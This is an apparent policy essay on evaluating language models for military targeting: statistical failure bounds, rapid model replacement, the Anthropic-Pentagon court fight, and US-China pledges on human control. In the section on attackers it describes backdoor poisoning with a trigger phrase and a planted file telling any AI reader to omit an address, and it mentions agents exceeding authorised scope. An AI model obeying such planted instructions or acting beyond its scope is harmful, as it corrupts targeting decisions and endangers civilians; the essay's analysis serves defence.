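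Staff can ask the same model for anything in a chat window, so nobody can list all its functions. The search for hazards then fails too, because evaluators can't work out what would happen if a function went wrong when they don't know staff use it. Before an analyst asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship, probably nobody had tested one on identifying nuclear components from a manifest and intercepted calls. Evaluators can study logs of past requests, but in a crisis staff will make requests that aren't in them.

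New versions undermine change control because nobody can tell from a list of changes which earlier tests still apply. The maker of the bus can say which camera it replaced, but a new language model may differ from the old one in every part. Developers cannot update Claude like ordinary software and have to train a complete replacement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

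The evaluation company Vals AI asked models to identify military targets in satellite pictures. In less than a year, the share of Claude's responses that marked any target rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4.5 to 92 per cent with Opus 5.5, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. The share for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The researchers link Claude's change to a document that Anthropic rewrote in January 2026 to set out how the model should behave. The figures measure willingness to mark a target, not accuracy. Still, a unit that had relied on the older Claude to decline such requests would have been wrong to expect the same of the newer one.

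Officials can also widen a system's scope without changing the model. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The doctrine describes current systems, in which a person initiates each action, and envisions ones in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. Evaluators, who now have to find out whether a model answers questions well, would then also have to find out whether it initiates actions when it shouldn't.

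Agents are hard to test because they choose their own steps. An agent with ten tools that takes eight steps could follow 100 million sequences (ten to the power of eight), not counting what it types into each tool. If it finds nothing in a military database, it might search the open web instead, although nobody decided that the web was a suitable source. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

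On 25 June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of Hegseth's pace-setting projects, with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials plan to start with decision-making and predictive targeting, and eventually to offer agents on one network so that units need not build their own.

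The Pentagon said the system would not select or strike targets autonomously and promised rigorous testing. Tucker (2026) noted in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that concerns about the power and governance of such agents persist. Because the agents scan continuously, their search is not limited to an analyst's question. Evaluators would have to check both whether each option was sound and what the agents overlooked.

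### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose evaluators do settle on one task, such as summarising a target file, and run a model on 300 files without finding a failure. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, each trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, statisticians look for the *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

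(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Evaluators can therefore claim a rate below 1 per cent after 300 clean trials and below 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so they would then need roughly 470 trials to claim a rate below 1 per cent.

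Even failure rates this low matter in a large air campaign. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery estimated that the US military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in Iran. At that pace, a failure rate of 1 per cent means about ten failures a day, and 0.1 per cent means about one.

The bound holds only for the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose 270 of the 300 trials used routine supply reports and 30 used target files. The claim of an error rate below 1 per cent is valid for that mix. For target files alone, the evaluators have 30 error-free trials, which support only a claim of "below 10 per cent".

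The trials also have to be independent. If evaluators reword 10 files in 30 ways each, but the model treats every version of a file alike, the 300 trials are in effect only 10. Those support only the claim that the error rate is below 26 per cent. The approximation 3/*n* would give 30 per cent, because it is less accurate for so few trials. The result also depends on the marking, since an evaluator who compares a summary with only one report will not notice that the model ignored another.

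### A new model every 30 days

The bound also applies to only one version of a model, so testers must start counting trials without a failure again when a new version arrives. Hegseth's 30-day rule therefore limits how much evidence they can collect before a model is supposed to be ready for use.

To complete 3,000 trials in 30 days, evaluators would have to run 100 a day. If an expert needs half an hour to check each summary against its sources, the checking takes 1,500 hours, or about nine people's full-time work for a month. A large military can staff that for one task. Testing two new models a month on five tasks each would require about 85 people every month.

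Evaluators can reduce the work by reusing test files and letting software mark the easy answers. Vals AI's results show that it is risky to save more work by assuming that a new version resembles the last one from the same company. Military-tuned frontier models, which had reached early deployment by September according to Vincent, add to the work. Tuning is further training, so results for the public version are no longer enough to establish how the tuned one behaves.

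The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that cloud companies and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations, based on evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut. The evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. A commander would need to know how many trials were run and what share involved target files to judge what a test that found no problems proves about targeting.

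Even a good test of the model does not cover the people who work with it. An Opinio Juris article argues that evaluators should test the model together with its data, its users, the command structure and the pace of work. The article cites a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and even if it is true, the figure measures only speed, so the assistant could still miss a school.

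### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/*n* bound assumes that tests resemble normal use, but an attacker looks for the unusual input that makes the model fail. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the training data so that the model calls any building a warehouse if the file contains a certain odd phrase. Evaluators who don't know the phrase could run 3,000 tests without a failure, and the attacker could still cause one whenever it was useful.

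An enemy that cannot access a model's training data can still forge the data the model receives later. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains why this is getting easier. Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which gives militaries a reason to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public sources, and AI can produce false images and documents in bulk. Forgeries meant only to fool a targeting system could also harm civilians or escalate a conflict.

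Documents can also contain instructions. A language model receives its user's request and the attached documents as text, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. A file on a captured laptop might instruct any AI that reads it to leave out a particular address. If a summarising tool follows that instruction, the result is one bad summary that an analyst might catch. An agent could act on it, for instance by passing a false report to other agents.

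Staff can leak secrets through their prompts. A request to compare the load limits of six bridges in one valley suggests where an army intends to cross, and the supplier could store the request if it is made on a public website. According to the court's order, Anthropic cannot see prompts on the Pentagon's systems. But secrets could still spread inside the network. A model that can search many databases might give a user material that the user is not cleared to see. Engineers can prevent this by restricting each search to documents the user may open. That restriction does not protect secrets in the model's training data, which the model may repeat without searching.

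Dependence on one supplier is a different kind of weakness. In March, according to CBS News, Claude was still the only large model operating on the Pentagon's classified systems. If its maker had gone bankrupt, or researchers had found a serious flaw, staff would have had no tested replacement. The move to eight authorised suppliers in May reduced that danger but added models to test. Companies that train on the same public text may also take in some of the same planted data.

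### Whether legal reviews reach the software

Governments also assess weapons for legality. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Pentagon rules require legal reviews of weapons too. Reviewers look at how a force expects to use the weapon. They ask, for example, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether users can direct it at a specific military target.

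On a narrow reading, software that ranks targets needs no such review, because it injures nobody and a person still chooses the weapon. The opposing argument is that the software counts as a "method", because a model that a headquarters uses to decide which buildings its officers consider is part of how it fights. The Pentagon's April doctrine strengthens that argument by including AI in the official procedure for choosing targets.

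According to The Straits Times, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons requires reviews to ensure that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not clearly cover decision-support software. An Opinio Juris article argues that the law should cover the systems that guide the use of weapons as well as the weapons, and that states should have to prove before deployment that such a system can operate lawfully. It also points out that AI companies' tests of whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

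Extending weapons reviews to language models would not solve the problem of scope. A lawyer can review a bomb's expected use because its users have agreed on what it is for. With a chatbot, the lawyer, like the engineer, would have to ask what it is for, and ask again after each new version.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets the scope

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over whether a supplier may set limits on a military's use of its model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

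For a while the Pentagon accepted this. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

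Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. He wrote that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, which is a claim about the model's operational design domain that evaluators could test. His argument on surveillance, that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law, is a political judgement that testing cannot settle.

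Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He declared that in December 2025 its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to media reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court in California found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

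Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

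Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, while Claude was still in use.

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose product could expose its systems to sabotage or interference. Hegseth issued his formal decision on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

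Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court granted a temporary block that month (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*) and a final judgment for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The judge found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them. She also ruled that the law in her case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that Anthropic did not fit that description.

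The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the courts applied different laws. The majority held that the law in its case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, does not require malicious intent, and that it was enough that Anthropic could shape Claude so that it would not perform a task the Pentagon needed.

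Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The California order describes such an incident in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. The refusals are therefore weak evidence about the military version, but they show that a test of one version may not apply to another.

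The two courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. The California order says that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that its limits on military use exist only in the contract. The Washington majority replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Both are right, because the supplier cannot control the installed model but has a great deal of control over the one that replaces it. Hegseth's 30-day rule increases that influence, because each replacement gives the supplier another chance to change what the model will do.

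Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed this on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, according to *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

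The case for the Pentagon's position is that commanders need to know their software will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide what its armed forces do. But "any lawful use" is a legal limit, and evaluators cannot work out from it which tasks to test. Ranking targets for an officer's approval may be lawful even if the model does it badly. Without the supplier's limits, the Pentagon has to decide for itself which tasks are suitable.

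Anthropic's two limits would not have provided that list either. Opinio Juris calls such red lines a low bar because they prohibit extreme uses but do not cover the tools that help people select targets. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms can be enforced, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI much of what it refused from Anthropic, but they do little to define the system's scope if they only repeat existing law.

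### Ways to narrow the scope

Probasco and colleagues recommend approving one task at a time, which would restore the list of functions. Evaluators could calculate a bound for each task and leave the rest unapproved. But the work grows quickly as tasks are added. In the Anthropic case, the Washington court accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude altogether because a "granular inquiry into every possible use" would have been slow, costly and uncertain. An evaluator who wants to approve a general-purpose model for everything would have to carry out the same inquiry.

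A restricted interface makes an approved list harder to ignore. Instead of a chat window, an analyst might get a form with two buttons, one to summarise the attached reports and one to find contradictions between them. Engineers can also restrict agents by removing tools, such as web access. An agent with three tools and a limit of four steps has at most 81 four-step sequences of tools, which evaluators could test one by one, although the agent's inputs to each tool would still vary. However, staff could not ask the unexpected questions they wanted a language model for, and a form would not protect against forged reports.

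Continuous testing can detect changes in the work as well as in the model, but it takes time. Suppose a headquarters checks 50 answers a week and the failure rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Over four weeks, the checkers would find an average of about six failures instead of two, enough to suspect that something had changed. By then the next model might be due, and officers would have acted on some of the unchecked answers.

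Staged release would let a new model start with work in which errors do less harm. It could spend its first month on administrative papers and its second reading real target files alongside the approved model, with nobody acting on its answers. A headquarters that handles 100 files a day would collect 3,000 trials in 30 days, though experts would still have to mark them. The model would take at least two months to reach live targeting, so commanders would often use an older version than the one on sale. Hegseth regards that delay as a failure. He may be right about drafting memos, but for target files the older model has the advantage of a known failure rate.

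Staged release and restricted interfaces work well together, because limiting users to a narrow form keeps the tasks the same while evidence accumulates. Neither requires the Pentagon to delay adopting models for paperwork.

### The comparison with a staff officer

Advocates of general-purpose models can reply that armies already rely on general staff officers who have no fixed list of tasks. Before posting a major to a headquarters, the army looks at exams, exercises and years of reports from superiors rather than testing the major on 3,000 target files, and it trusts the major to handle a new problem. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, an article for the AI supplier Scale, compare most language models so far to "clever junior staffers".

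This works for people partly because their abilities tend to go together. An officer who can explain a complicated intelligence report will almost certainly notice if two dates in it conflict. A language model may explain the report well and miss the conflict, so its success on a hard task is weaker evidence of how it will do on an easy one. Officers also change little from one month to the next, whereas a headquarters that replaces its model every few weeks may not be able to rely on what it learned about the previous one.

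If one of 50 officers misreads a certain kind of photograph, the other 49 may not, but if all 50 rely on the same model, they can all misread it at once.

The comparison also gives less support to unrestricted use than it seems to, because armies limit what officers may do. They require clearances and qualifications, supervise new arrivals and do not ask a supply officer to plan an air strike just because it would be lawful. An army that treated a language model the same way would start it on simple work and widen its duties as its record grew, much as in a staged release.

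A model is easier to assess than an officer in one respect, because an army can run it through thousands of old target files in a day, repeat the test with the names and dates changed, and apply the results to every copy of that version. Experts need longer to mark the model's answers, and the army will never use their results if it installs the next version before they finish.

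## Whether rivals can bind each other to human control

A headquarters that widens a model's duties slowly may worry that an enemy headquarters is moving faster. It would worry less if both sides had promised to keep people in charge and each could check that the other was keeping its promise. In November 2026 an American official announced such a promise, but no way to check it.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC on 20 November that Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the interview he said the agreement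 was that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

### What each government has confirmed

Bessent's phrases describe different rules. "Any military decisions" could include an analyst's choice of which building to photograph, whereas a rule about launching operations might require one approval at the start. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and Trump's order to begin the war covered them all if a person has to approve only the operation. If each strike needs its own approval, a person spending ten minutes on each would need almost 2,200 hours. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, points out that the administration has not explained which rule it means.

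China's published account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention armed forces. This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. The lack of any reported agreement on military AI is noticeable because Xinhua reported that the two sides had agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

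According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told reporters that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but the White House did not respond to a request for details. On 26 November a journalist mentioned the summit to China's defence ministry and asked whether Beijing would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary. The ministry's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), shows that its spokesman, Chen Xi, promised to work with Washington to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" but did not mention AI in that answer. Two days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

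The two governments have used the same words for different things before. After their summit in May, both described a relationship of "strategic stability". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, China's foreign minister gave the phrase a broader political meaning, including respect for China's "core interests". AI guardrails were also on the agenda, but TNW reported that the summit did not produce the signed text many people expected.

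### The nuclear promise of 2024

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The two accounts are stronger evidence of a shared commitment than one side's television interview, although neither promise is a treaty or provides for inspections.

The nuclear promise is also narrower and easier to keep. Both sides know what counts as using a nuclear weapon, and very few people can order it. Leaders have little reason to hand that decision to software even if a rival does, because a mistake could destroy their own country. A mistaken air strike on a foreign building usually does the attacker far less harm.

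Even in the nuclear case, human control over the final decision is not enough if the information is wrong. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report a false alarm. If software had passed the warning straight to the leadership, a person would still have made the decision, but on false information. The United States addressed this in its 2022 nuclear policy review by promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. A similar rule for conventional strikes would cover the language model that summarises the target file as well as the officer who approves it.

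### How a system can comply while nobody judges

Suppose a language model reads the reports on 200 sites and nominates 30 as targets. It describes each in two sentences, and other software recommends a weapon and drafts the order. An officer sees the 30 descriptions, has a minute for each and approves them all.

This arrangement satisfies every version of Bessent's promise, because a person took part in each decision, the software did not act autonomously, and a commander had already approved the whole operation. But the officer never saw the other 170 sites or the original reports, and had no independent evidence, which people seem to need to resist bad advice.

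A stricter rule could require approvers to open at least one original source, give them a minimum time for each target and let them refuse without justifying it to a superior. Each requirement would make it harder to approve a target without properly reviewing it, but checking compliance would reveal more of how a headquarters works, so neither military is likely to let the other do it.

### What an inspector could check

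Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, each side could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and a government could not change that number in a few seconds. Human control over AI would be harder to verify. An inspector in a command post might see an "approve" button on a screen, but engineers could remove it after the visit. The same model might also summarise supply reports in the morning and nominate targets in the afternoon.

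Tamper-evident records would help a little. Software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a set of records, and changing even one character produces a different code. A military could give each day's code to a neutral party without revealing the records. After a disputed strike, the military could release that day's records, and anyone could recalculate the code to check that nobody had altered them since the code was handed over. But this would not show that the original entries were true, or that no second system operated without records.

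The pace of a campaign gives outsiders another clue about human control. US forces struck 2,000 targets within 96 hours in Iran. If five officers had approved them all during those four days, each working twelve hours a day, they could have spent at most 7.2 minutes per target on average. With 50 officers, the limit would be 72 minutes. A foreign government seldom knows the number of approvers, and officers may have reviewed many of the targets before the war. Outsiders also can't make this calculation until the strikes have begun, so it can't reassure anyone beforehand.

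Promises about conduct are easier to check when both sides witness that conduct. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how well their forces had followed an agreed code for encounters at sea and in the air. Both crews know if one ship passes too close to another, but if an officer fails to read a target file, the other military does not see it.

### American rules at home

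A foreign government might find the American promise more credible if US law already required human control. The main existing rule, Directive 3000.09, is a Pentagon policy, not a law. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. In June, Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

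The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it, and it allows senior officials to approve such weapons. The US government could argue that a commander who activates one is "involved".

It is less clear whether the directive covers decision support. It mentions software that identifies possible targets, draws an operator's attention to them and prioritises them, all tasks that Maven and its language models can assist with. But it lists these as functions of a weapon system, and a platform that gives recommendations to a headquarters is not obviously a weapon system, even if it later sends the firing order to one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's narrow reading therefore fits the text better than Annett and Giordano's broader one, though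 the Pentagon could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills in June 2026. One is the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, and the other is called the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act. Frudd describes their aims as preserving human accountability and judgement, and protecting human skills as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by 22 November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Kelly will have to reintroduce them if they don't pass by early January. His party is due to control both chambers in the next Congress.

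### The United Nations and the REAIM summits

Most countries have supported UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, but several of the states whose support matters most have not. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, while the United States voted in favour. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee and five opposed it, including the United States and Russia.

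These resolutions are not binding. Negotiators in Geneva have discussed possible rules for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which limits weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their mandate gave them until the treaty's 2026 review conference to finish. They work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for a ban in November.

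A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not cover a language model that nominates targets for an officer to approve. In another, more relevant resolution of December 2024, the General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The resolution passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, but it too contains no binding limits.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, cover decision support as well as weapons. Their declarations are voluntary, but governments have become less willing to sign them.

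| Summit | Governments that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The A Coruña text affirmed human responsibility and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Washington and Beijing may each have refused to sign because they did not control the forum, rather than because they opposed every measure. But nine months later Bessent claimed that the two had agreed on human involvement, which makes their refusal to sign a voluntary text on the same theme harder to explain.

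### Steps that need less trust

Rivals could instead warn each other when something goes wrong. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

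Suppose American forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of the chatbot's false report. Officials could have used the channel to tell Beijing that the boarding was a mistake. But a state that had boarded the ship deliberately could also blame its software. Beijing would have more reason to believe the explanation if Washington had already reported smaller errors that were embarrassing and gave it no advantage.

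A crisis channel also depends on someone answering it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Contact has improved since then. The two militaries held their fourth meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026), a briefing by China's Ministry of National Defense. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent has discussed the AI channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Both men mainly handle economic policy, so they would need to connect the channel to the officers who manage a crisis at sea.

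Shared definitions require no inspections, but agreeing on them is harder than it looks. In Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing respected Washington's use of "super intelligence", but went on using "artificial intelligence". A government looking for a loophole could claim that a promise about super intelligence does not apply to today's chatbots. In 2018 China proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that covered only weapons people could not stop once they had started, which would exclude any weapon with an off switch. Negotiators could test their wording on a few dozen invented cases, such as the officer with 30 nominations, and publish those they disagree on.

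A military can also adopt testing standards on its own. It could require reviewers to catch a fixed share of planted errors before a new model is used in live targeting, and publish the method while keeping the scores secret. A rival could copy the method without admitting it. Bessent expects the dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful, but a test of a commercial model does not show how well a targeting staff checks the model's answers.

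### Whether restraint rewards the cheat

The strategic objection to a promise of human control is that it would slow down a military that kept it but not a rival that cheated. At the summit in A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent disagrees, at least about major operations, and told CNBC that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He is right if the promise only means that a person must order a war to begin, because that does not slow a military down. His argument would be weaker if the promise required careful review of every target.

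The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a strong example for the sceptics. It had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. But the United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and the Soviet programme did not win Moscow the Cold War. The American decision made sense despite the Soviet cheating because it had not depended on Soviet honesty.

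The risk of holding back also depends on the target. A slow review could be fatal against an incoming missile, but a military that spends ten minutes comparing a building's file with a recent photograph loses little, even if its rival is cheating.
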